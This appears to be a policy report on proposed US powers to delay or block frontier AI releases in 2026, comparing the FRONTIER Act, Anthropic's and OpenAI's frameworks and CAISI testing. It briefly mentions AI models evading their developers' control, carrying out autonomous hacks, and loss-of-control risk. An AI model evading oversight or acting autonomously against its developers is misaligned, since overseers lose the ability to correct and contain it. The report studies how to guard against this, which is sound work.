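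The threat of legislation seems weaker, because both companies say they want some kind of binding rule. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases under a clear statute. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026). The companies had more reason to fear a strict rule that the White House wrote in a hurry. In early May, Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, had talked publicly about a process for proving models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". By June, officials were designing the voluntary framework with developers, and a company that cooperated could hope to influence it. OpenAI mentioned this work when it explained its decision.

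Trump also has powers under the Defense Production Act, which he has not used to hold models back. The Act lets a president direct private industry for national defence, and an earlier administration used it to make AI companies disclose information. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) noted that companies still needed to keep the government happy even though Trump had not invoked the Act.

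A request has some advantages over an order. Officials can tailor it to one model and end it as soon as they are satisfied. OpenAI's 20 or so partners had access to GPT-5.6 throughout, whereas the June order cut off everybody. But a request sets no deadline for the review and gives the company no decision to appeal. Without a deadline, Altman was guessing when he told staff that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

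### Licensing without a law

The June order on AI security bars the use of its review provisions to create a mandatory licence. Critics argue that the administration created one anyway by acting case by case. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an essay by Adam Conner, makes this argument most fully. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the administration set the standards a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the public may have it. He sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, which makes OpenAI's agreement to a "voluntary" preview weak evidence of what it would have done freely.

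Conner also worries about abuse. The administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or delay one company's release while allowing a competitor's. Both cases are hypothetical, and Conner grants that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but objects that outsiders can't tell. Conner wants Congress to write a temporary power with safeguards.

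People who usually oppose technology regulation have reached a similar conclusion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said it was now clear that government vetting was "not voluntary at all". In the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he objected to a system in which companies out of political favour could have to pull models from the world market late on a Friday. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for a licence.

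When reporters wrote in July that OpenAI had a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the official also called testing and meetings voluntary and pointed to the June order. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) reports that Sacks, who by then had left his post as AI czar, had defended the action against Anthropic as a way to keep people from getting a "cyber weapon". But by the end of June, he was warning that America would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

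The critics are mostly right about June. For 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreign users, which in effect closed the models to Americans too. Lutnick then announced that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (quoted in speechmap, *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, 2026). That wording is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies decide for themselves.

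The word "licensing" fits GPT-5.6 less well, because OpenAI kept a legal right to release the model and chose not to use it. It also suggests more order than there was. A real licensing system has an application, a standard and usually a way to challenge a refusal, so in some ways developers would be better off with one. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for several of these missing pieces, including its standards, its legal authority and the recourse open to companies, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026).

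### Is a hold a prior restraint on speech?

A *prior restraint* is a government measure that stops speech before anyone publishes it. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, partly because official censors long controlled printing presses. The law normally punishes defamation or obscenity after publication. If an AI model is a kind of speech, a rule that makes its developer wait for approval before releasing it looks a lot like a prior restraint.

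*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) gives two reasons to think that model output is protected speech. First, Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, even if a machine wrote it. Second, developers make editorial choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse, much as a platform does when it selects posts. Other legal scholars reply that nobody with constitutional rights is communicating when a model produces text, because the model has no rights and neither the developer nor the user has expressed that particular message.

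Even if the text counts as speech, the government may be restricting something else. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but probably not its parameters. It classifies a limit on open release or on customers' access as an administrative prior restraint, and concludes that courts would probably permit such a limit, but only if Congress authorised it. The 2026 holds may lack that authorisation, since no statute specifically sets up a review of AI releases.

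The government's purpose also matters. Thierer, who raises the prior restraint objection, acknowledged in May that the government could probably regulate some aspects of a model's safety without affecting speech, though he said such regulation might affect speech at some point, according to a newsletter article reproduced on the website of Encode, an advocacy group. Limits on hacking are a good candidate for regulation that doesn't affect speech. Code that breaks into a water utility has a practical effect when it runs, even if it also expresses something, and officials asked for limits on that ability without objecting to any opinion.

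But the June order was much broader than the concern behind it. Customers lost a model that wrote essays and explained contracts because it could also be made to find software flaws. A filter for the dangerous requests would be far easier to defend, and the dispute ended with roughly that. speechmap objects to the filter too, calling it the first government-negotiated speech boundary in a frontier model, with no published standard and no means of review. The objection seems overstated for a filter that blocks requests to find and exploit software flaws. It would be serious if officials used the same private talks to influence what a model says about politics, which would be difficult to detect without a public record.

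Anthropic might have had a better constitutional argument if it had claimed retaliation, meaning that the government was punishing it for what it had said. In March a judge temporarily stopped the government from calling the company a supply-chain risk and described the label as "classic First Amendment retaliation", CPTV reported. To challenge the export order on the same grounds, Anthropic would have had to show that officials acted because of the earlier quarrel. The government could answer with Kessler's testimony that officials had evaluated the risks, but the strength of that answer depends on the evaluation, which the public has not seen.

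## What would a legal power to stop a release look like?

Congress has never passed a law specifically allowing an official to stop the release of an AI model, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department had to rely on its export rules. Several bills would now create that power, either by allowing emergency orders against particular models or by requiring approval for every model before release.

The FRONTIER Act relies on emergency orders and sets out the procedure in detail. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would set up a gate. Anthropic's proposal falls between the two, although Dario Amodei introduced it with a comparison to aviation that suggests a strict gate.

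### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the text comes from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. Lori Trahan, the leading Democratic sponsor, has since revised the text, and the new version may differ on some points below.

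Most of the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), deals with audits and transparency reports. The power to stop a model is in section 8. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

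- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a risk can qualify even when the disaster itself is not close. A model that could help someone build a cyber weapon next year arguably presents a risk today. A court might still read "imminent" more strictly, on the grounds that Congress must have meant the word to have some effect.

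It is unclear whether Fable 5 would have met this test in June. Anthropic found that eight other models could produce the same demonstration attack, so it could have argued that the help was already publicly available. But the Secretary could have cited a separate clause, which excludes public information only if people can get it from a source other than an AI model. The outcome would have depended largely on whether the workaround unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, which was disputed.

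Section 8 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise this threshold by regulation but could not lower it. That is a weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Section 8 would not cover a dangerous model trained below the threshold until Congress passed another law.

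#### From a warning to an order

The Secretary could act on warnings from anyone, but the bill creates one formal route for them. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an independent verification organisation. This private, government-licensed body checks whether the developer is controlling catastrophic risks well enough. If the verifier decides that a model's safeguards fall short and the risk is imminent, it must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. Smaller frontier developers don't need a verifier, so the Secretary would have to learn of their problems in some other way.

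The verifier asks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model can pass despite some danger. The Secretary applies a different test and doesn't have to weigh the benefits. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, who would presumably know more about AI, but can reject the advice.

The Secretary must start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must notify the developer, hear its side and give it a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip these steps if the danger is too imminent to wait, but must explain why in writing and promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem after issuing the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary can't issue a second one for the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed.

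The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force. The final order needs a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the department has published testing methods that bear on the question, the Secretary must also apply them to the model. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

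The Secretary could issue a narrow order that cuts off one category of customers, bans a single use, or allows a model only with certain safeguards. Commerce could therefore have demanded a better filter for Fable 5 without taking the model away from everyone. An order can also be very broad, covering development and internal use as well as release. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order extends to modified versions of the model and to later models that learned substantially from its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

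#### The only permitted route

Section 8 would also take power away from the government. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes it as the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The text specifically includes the president. If officials used another law for that purpose, their action would be unenforceable and the developer could sue.

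The June export letter looks like the sort of action the sponsors had in mind, but officials could try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter relied on rules about military intelligence and emerging technology. A court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

Private requests are harder to control. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include the request that OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6. But OpenAI would have had to enforce the clause by suing the officials whose goodwill it wanted to keep.

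### Heron under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose the July text is law and applies to Heron, the invented model due for release on 1 September. Its developer is large enough to need a verifier. On 20 August, the verifier watches Heron break into the replica bank and concludes that the risk is imminent. The table shows the case through the end of one renewal.

| Date | Event | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
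| 20 August | The verifier reaches its conclusion | The verifier has 72 hours to refer the case |
| 23 August | The verifier refers Heron to the Secretary | None for the Secretary's response |
| 24 August | The Secretary notifies the developer and gives it five days to fix the problem | No minimum period |
| 29 August | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once | 45 days at most |
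| 1 September | Congress receives a copy | Three days after the order |
| 8 September | The developer asks for a hearing | 10 days after the order |
| 8 October | The Secretary upholds the order after the hearing | 30 days after the request |
| 12 October | The Secretary issues a final order | The provisional order would have lapsed on 13 October |
| 10 January | The Secretary renews the final order on its last day | 90 days after the final order |
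| 10 April | The renewed order lapses | 90 days after the renewal |

The default favours release at every stage. If the Secretary does nothing by 13 October, the developer can ship Heron. If the Secretary misses the deadline for deciding the developer's case, they cannot make a final order until they decide it, and the provisional order still expires on 13 October. Officials who are slow or short of staff will therefore lose their power over the model.

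The developer could speed things up by asking for a hearing on 29 August. The Secretary would then have to decide by 28 September, and the provisional order would lapse seven days after the decision unless a final order had replaced it. The Secretary has the burden of showing adequate evidence for the order, but the hearing's independence is limited because either the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks decides whether the evidence is adequate.

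Fixing the model may be quicker. Each order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it when the developer meets them. Suppose the order on Heron requires the model to fail against the replica bank 50 times in a row. If it does so with new filters by 20 September, the developer can apply to end the order and must get an answer by 4 October. Heron would then go on sale about a month late.

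The two orders together can last no more than 135 days unless the Secretary renews the final order, even if the developer can't fix Heron. Defying them would cost the developer up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. The Secretary could also stop the developer's staff from using Heron. A complete ban might be unwise, because the staff probably need to run the model to repair it. The Secretary could instead permit that work and forbid all other use.

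### How close does Anthropic's framework come to a gate?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that frontier models should have to go through technical testing and auditing, as aeroplanes do, and that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they don't meet high standards of safety. A regulator certifies a new aircraft design before airlines carry passengers in it, so the comparison suggests that every frontier model would need permission before release.

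Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay on 10 June, would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. To be covered, a developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may need less computing power in future, and suggests that a threshold based on what models can do might then make more sense.

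These developers would test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. They would publish a report on their overall risks at least every six months, and a system card whenever they put a substantially more capable model on general release. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the government.

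Each developer would also have to engage an outside evaluator with no financial interest in it. The evaluator would get the unredacted reports, access to the most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, including any disagreement about how large the risks are. Because developers might choose the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. A government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself.

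#### What the agency could do

The framework offers lawmakers a menu of enforcement options and doesn't commit to one. Under the main option, a government agency would look for four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
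4. The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from its models as deployed, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could start by fining a developer, then ban it from deploying any further covered models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict access to models already in use. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers might begin with lighter powers and revisit the choice as models become more capable and evaluators more experienced.

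Under this sequence, a developer in good standing does not have to wait for a verdict before releasing a model. The system card is due when the model goes on general release, and the evaluator reviews a risk report that may come out months later. A developer could release Heron on 1 September and learn in December that an evaluator considers it dangerous. The agency could then fine the developer, restrict Heron if the danger was extreme, and block the developer's next model. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of the proposal, accurately describes this as a power to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, though for a first violation it would mostly deter.

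Once the agency has banned further deployments, though, the framework is stricter than the FRONTIER Act. The ban would last until the developer corrects the violation, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary has to keep acting to keep a release on hold.

The two proposals also differ in how much discretion they give officials. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can rely on the department's own view of the danger but must find that it is imminent. Anthropic's framework doesn't require imminence, but one of its suggested safeguards would forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Only the developer or the evaluator could establish that a model was too dangerous. This would make it harder for an official to target a developer for political reasons, since the official would first need an unfavourable evaluation. It would also leave the agency unable to act on something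 CAISSI's testers had found but the evaluator had missed, unless the law gave those testers the evaluator's role.

Another suggested safeguard would require the agency to go to court for every remedy. If the danger were imminent, the agency might be able to impose a temporary remedy first, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

Amodei had a reason to leave the details open. He wrote that when Anthropic sets itself a rigid list of safety requirements, items that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. A law is much harder to change than a company's own policy, so this is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute. It is a weaker argument against requiring approval before release, because Congress could let a regulator update the tests.

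Schiff's bill would go further than Anthropic proposes. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would create a full licensing regime in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. They think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Unlike an emergency order, licensing can catch a dangerous model that nobody has warned the Secretary about, but it also delays harmless models.

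### Anthropic's stake in the rules

Anthropic would gain from some rules and lose from others, so its proposal needs the same scrutiny as any company's. It already publishes system cards and risk reports, so a requirement to publish them would mean less new work for it than for a rival starting from nothing. Amodei wrote that the company intends to provide "substantial financial backing" for its policy proposals.

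Anthropic's proposed framework would exempt any developer that neither earns $500 million a year from AI nor spends $1 billion a year on research and development. This exemption responds to a common criticism that strict safety rules protect large companies, which can afford lawyers and evaluators that new competitors can't. The framework would also hold models of equal ability to the same standards, whoever made them, and fines would rise with a company's global revenue.

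That answers the charge for start-ups, but only partly for a company that has just crossed a threshold. Such a company might have large research costs and very little revenue, and a ban on its next model could ruin it. Anthropic could probably survive the same ban by selling its existing models. Still, it is harder to see the proposal as a plan by incumbents to shut out competitors when the largest developers disagree about it. OpenAI has proposed a competing scheme that doesn't include a government power to delay releases.

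The limits on the agency deserve more suspicion than the thresholds. A rule that officials can't act on their own assessment of a model protects developers from abuse, but it also protects them from a competent regulator. Anthropic gained another reason to want such a rule two days after it published the framework, when Lutnick's letter took its best models offline.

### Other bills and their prospects

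U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would require developers to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model, including its parameters, at least 21 days before release. The NSA could then offer security guidance, but developers would not have to follow it or wait for government approval to release the model.

The bill would also create an AI Risk Board within NIST. The NIST director, the Secretaries of Commerce and the Treasury, and the heads of CISA and the NSA would each choose members. Outside experts, including some from AI companies, would also sit on the board. The board would work out which abilities make a model a serious risk, but it would not rule on the release of individual models.

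Under Warner's bill, a developer that failed to give the NSA access to a model would have seven days to withdraw it and hand it over for testing. If it didn't, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The bill therefore could not punish a developer for a bad test result.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would work similarly. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme, which is a weaker condition than requiring the system to pass.

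Interest in a direct power to stop models grew in July, after an OpenAI model carried out an autonomous hack. A House bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsors, wanted to add rules on keeping models contained and to have a committee work on the Act in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

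The newest bills are stronger. In early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious ones: the revised FRONTIER Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. Anthropic had argued in June that Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the company's own proposal.

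| Proposal | Who examines the model | Who could stop it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | A private verifier, for the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary | Went to two House committees in July; Trahan has revised it |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The regulator, by withholding approval | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The government | Discussion draft |
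| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an outside evaluator | An agency, possibly through a court | A company's proposal, with no legal force |
| Warner's bill | The NSA | Nobody, if the developer gives access on time | Senate bill, not law |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | Nobody on the basis of a bad result alone | Dates from September 2025, not law |

None of these is likely to become law soon. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported that members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. That same week, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, wrote that the chance to act before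 the November elections had essentially gone. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then.

The new Congress may be keener to regulate, but the president can veto what it passes. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump in September as still opposed to regulation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the threat of a veto as a reason for Congress to write lighter rules. Trump would have another reason to veto a bill like the FRONTIER Act, because he can already get models delayed with a phone call or an export letter, and section 8 would replace those methods with a written finding, deadlines and a court.

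The White House is meanwhile asking for some of the same things without a law. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors resemble the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, but no statute sets out what happens when one finds something alarming.

### Disclosure, courts and Congress

The Center for American Progress says any temporary power to restrict a model should come with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts, and possibly a way for Congress to override an order. It wants these limits to apply whichever law officials use, and to cover open-weight models too.

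The FRONTIER Act handles disclosure well once an order is final. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, and must justify any redactions. But the July text doesn't require the Secretary to publish a provisional order. Congressional committees would get a copy within three days, and the developer could presumably announce the order, but the public might have no official account of it for 45 days.

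Under Anthropic's framework, the public would learn much more about models than about the government. Developers would publish their risk reports, and evaluators would publish their criticisms. The framework doesn't require the agency to publish its decisions, though a lawsuit would normally reveal them. If the agency privately persuaded a developer to wait, there might be no public record.

The FRONTIER Act's weak point is judicial review. A developer generally can't challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary has issued a final one. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, the developer may never get a ruling on whether it was lawful. The holds on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 lasted 18 and 13 days, so both would have fitted well within the provisional stage, with no judge involved and no duty to publish. The Secretary would have had to give the developers reasons and a chance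 to fix the problem, which is better than what happened, but even the internal hearing might have come too late to matter.

After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within ten days of the filing but has no deadline for a ruling, and the order stays in force unless the court decides otherwise. The judge can overturn the order if it is "arbitrary" or unlawful, but not merely because the judge would have assessed the danger differently. This is the usual standard for reviewing agencies, and it makes sense for a technical judgement, but a developer with a reasonable case could still lose if the Secretary's case is also reasonable.

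The delay before a court can step in might be unconstitutional if releasing a model counts as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must either license a film or go to court within a brief period, and must prove that the First Amendment doesn't protect the film. The FRONTIER Act instead delays court review for 45 days, with an exception for claims that section 8 itself is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether a developer could use this exception to argue that a particular order violated its free-speech rights. *Freedman* probably doesn't apply if the government is restricting a model's ability to hack rather than speech.

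One option in Anthropic's framework is to make the agency sue first. That would fit *Freedman* much better and satisfy the Center for American Progress on access to courts. But the framework would also let the agency impose remedies directly, with expedited review afterwards.

Neither proposal gives Congress a way to override an order. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to send Congress each order and a report at least twice a year, but members who disagreed with an order would have to pass a new law to end it. Congress couldn't give itself a quicker method, such as a vote of one chamber, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that it can undo an executive decision of this kind only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The president whose Secretary had issued the order could veto that measure.

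Congress could get around the veto by making every order expire after a set limit, such as two renewals, unless Congress passed a measure extending it. The president would then need Congress's approval to keep a model off the market for longer.

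## What do designs without a power to delay rely on?

Some supporters of compulsory testing don't want the testers to be able to stop a release. OpenAI published a detailed plan of this kind on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his executive order. Britain's AI Security Institute already works without a power to delay, and the state laws on which OpenAI based its plan don't create one either.

All these arrangements rely on someone, nearly always the developer, to act on an alarming result without being ordered to. The developer may act because its own staff are worried, because the public will read the result, or because it expects to end up in court.

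### OpenAI's plan for compulsory testing

The plan, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), starts with the testers. Congress would make CAISI permanent, fund it properly, give it access to classified computers and let it hire quickly. Testing would become compulsory only once the centre had enough expertise and capacity. A release would then go through five steps:

1. The developer of one of the most capable models submits it to CAISI before public release. A later version needs a new evaluation only if it crosses a threshold, which lawmakers would have to set.
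2. CAISI tests what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains with the safeguards in place.
3. CAISI recommends changes. It can't approve or block the release.
4. The developer decides whether to release the model. It must publish CAISI's findings and explain how it responded.
5. If CAISI misses a deadline fixed by statute, the developer may release the model without penalty, even if the centre was simply short of staff or computers.

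OpenAI doesn't say how long the deadline should be, or whether the developer must publish the findings before the release. Publishing before the release matters because customers and journalists have much more influence over a launch that hasn't happened yet.

Suppose the law allows 30 days for testing, and the developer of the invented model Heron submits it on 2 August. On 20 August the testers see it break into the replica bank, and they recommend offering it only to banks and security firms for two months. The developer thinks better filters will be enough, so it releases Heron to everyone on 1 September. It complies fully with the law by publishing the seven break-ins with a page explaining why it disagrees. If CAISI had needed until 5 September to finish, the developer could still have launched on 1 September, with no finding to publish.

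### What would make a developer listen?

OpenAI relies on several kinds of pressure, and the first is publicity. A warning from government testers is harder to dismiss than one from a campaigner, and a bank might hesitate to buy a model that government testers have warned about. But a warning could also attract customers, because some would take a finding that a model is exceptionally good at hacking as a sign that it is exceptionally good at programming.

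Two weeks after OpenAI published the plan, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, released a clause-by-clause critique with the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). The critique points out that developers would also write their own safety reports and choose what to redact as a trade secret or a security risk. It suggests that a regulator should receive a confidential, unredacted copy. The problem is smaller for CAISI's own findings, since the centre would know what a developer had left out of the published version, but it would still need the freedom to say that something was missing.

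Audits are meant to catch developers that don't do what they promised. Each large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it followed the safety rules and its own framework. Khan objects that the developer would be paying its own auditor and that hardly anyone is qualified to do the work yet. OpenAI's answer to the shortage is that CAISI should certify private assessors and help fund new ones. Khan replies that there are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could do the assessments themselves, perhaps sooner and with more independence.

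The plan also includes periodic technical assessments, separate from the audits, of powerful models in internal use. These would track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Unlike tests before release, the assessments would cover models that a developer doesn't intend to release.

Liability applies after something has gone wrong. OpenAI says companies should remain accountable for severe harms, without "blanket safe harbors". Khan notes that this leaves most legal questions unanswered, including how careful a developer must be, who may sue, and whether following the rules counts as a defence. Still, liability and disclosure would reinforce each other. A developer that publicly rejected a CAISI recommendation would struggle to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care. For harms of an ordinary size, this combination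 may be the plan's strongest pressure on developers.

Liability is a much weaker safeguard against catastrophe. Khan points out that damages don't undo a biological attack. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so a catastrophe costs it no more than a smaller disaster that would also bankrupt it. Dario Amodei wants companies to stay liable even when they comply with AI laws, but he doesn't think liability alone can ensure safety. Mowshowitz, whom this report earlier called thezvi, agrees on both points (Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

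Finally, OpenAI's plan would ban federal agencies from running unevaluated frontier systems on government devices and from buying products that depend on such systems for sensitive work. Khan considers this one of the more enforceable parts of the plan, because the government already controls what it buys. A developer whose model had launched after a missed deadline would still have a reason to let CAISI finish the tests. But the ban applies only to unevaluated models, so a model that did badly in its evaluation would remain eligible unless an agency chose to avoid it.

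### The case for leaving the decision with the developer

OpenAI's design has some advantages, including speed. A developer would know the date by which it could launch, whereas the hold on GPT-5.6 had no fixed end. It could also give customers at home and abroad the same date, and officials couldn't prolong a review by asking for another test.

The design also makes it clear who is responsible. The developer knows the model best and is the only one that can fix it. If it launches the model against advice and people get hurt, it can't blame a regulator for approving the release. When a regulator must approve releases, the developer and the regulator can each blame the other.

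Officials who can't withhold permission also have less to offer in exchange for favours. A White House that disliked a company couldn't use CAISI's tests to delay its products. Khan, who is critical of much of the plan, accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim. The protection is incomplete because the plan, unlike the FRONTIER Act, has no clause to stop officials from using other laws against a model. Commerce could still send a letter like the one that took Fable 5 offline.

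Perhaps the best argument for designs without a power to delay is that testers will make mistakes, and a mistaken recommendation does far less harm than a mistaken ban. CAISI has a small budget and no permanent director, and the science of testing is young. Testers who can only advise may also give earlier warnings. If a bad finding would stop a launch worth billions of dollars, the testers would want to be very sure of it, and the company's lawyers would contest it. Developers already give CAISI versions of their models without safeguards, and they might share less if the results could keep a product off the market.

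These advantages are greatest when a developer can correct a mistake after launch by adding a filter or withdrawing the model. They are much smaller for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

OpenAI also stood to gain from its own design, which would have let it release GPT-5.6 to everyone in June instead of limiting the launch. That is a reason to look closely at the parts OpenAI left vague, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

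### How much depends on CAISI's capacity?

Khan's main criticism is that the compulsory evaluation binds developers only when CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. When the centre is overloaded, models are released without a finding, so the requirement is weakest when the most models are arriving. Khan thinks it gets precaution backwards to let a model through because the regulator is too busy to evaluate it.

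Anthropic's recent releases give a rough idea of how often that might happen. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Haiku is Anthropic's small model and would probably fall below the threshold. Fable and Mythos might need only one evaluation between them if they are versions of the same model. That leaves about two evaluations in ten weeks. If five developers kept up this pace, CAISI would start about one evaluation a week. With a 30-day deadline, it would have about four under way at any time.

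That workload isn't unreasonable for a centre that had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May. But each new evaluation would have to cover hacking, weapons, loss of control and the quality of the safeguards. Developers also tend to release models in response to each other's launches, so the work would come in bursts. CAISI has about $10 million a year, while Khan reports that the House draft from which the FRONTIER Act emerged implied about $100 million a year. The main difficulties would be hiring experts whom AI companies also want and setting up classified computers. Running tests takes little computing power compared with training a model.

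Khan's criticism is therefore right about a CAISI close to its present size. OpenAI's plan partly answers it by not making testing compulsory until the centre is ready. However, the plan doesn't specify who would decide when that is, and if Congress never funded the centre properly, the requirement would never take effect.

OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same dangers once the federal framework is in place. Khan fears that Congress would override the state laws first, leaving a period when they are gone and the federal rules don't work yet. Congress can override state laws with a sentence, but CAISI may need years to develop good tests for dangers like loss of control, which nobody has an agreed way to measure.

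More money could help CAISI finish every evaluation on time, but even a perfectly staffed CAISI would have no way to stop a release. The developer would still decide what to do about any findings. Khan calls the result "a well-funded government red team" (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure requirement attached.

Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs out of time. This would be a small and fairly safe power to delay, because officials could use it only to finish a test. The law would also have to pause the time limit while CAISI waited for access or information. Otherwise a developer could gain by answering questions slowly.

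OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. In September its global affairs chief, Lehane, called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop (*The AI policy window is open*, 2026). He also endorsed two California bills on the qualifications and independence of AI assessors, which respond to the shortage of auditors. But Lehane still recommended the June plan and didn't propose letting an agency order a developer to stop.

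### Britain's voluntary testing

The British institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, so it helps show what greater capacity can achieve without a power to delay. It depends on developers' consent earlier than OpenAI's plan would, because they don't have to submit their models.

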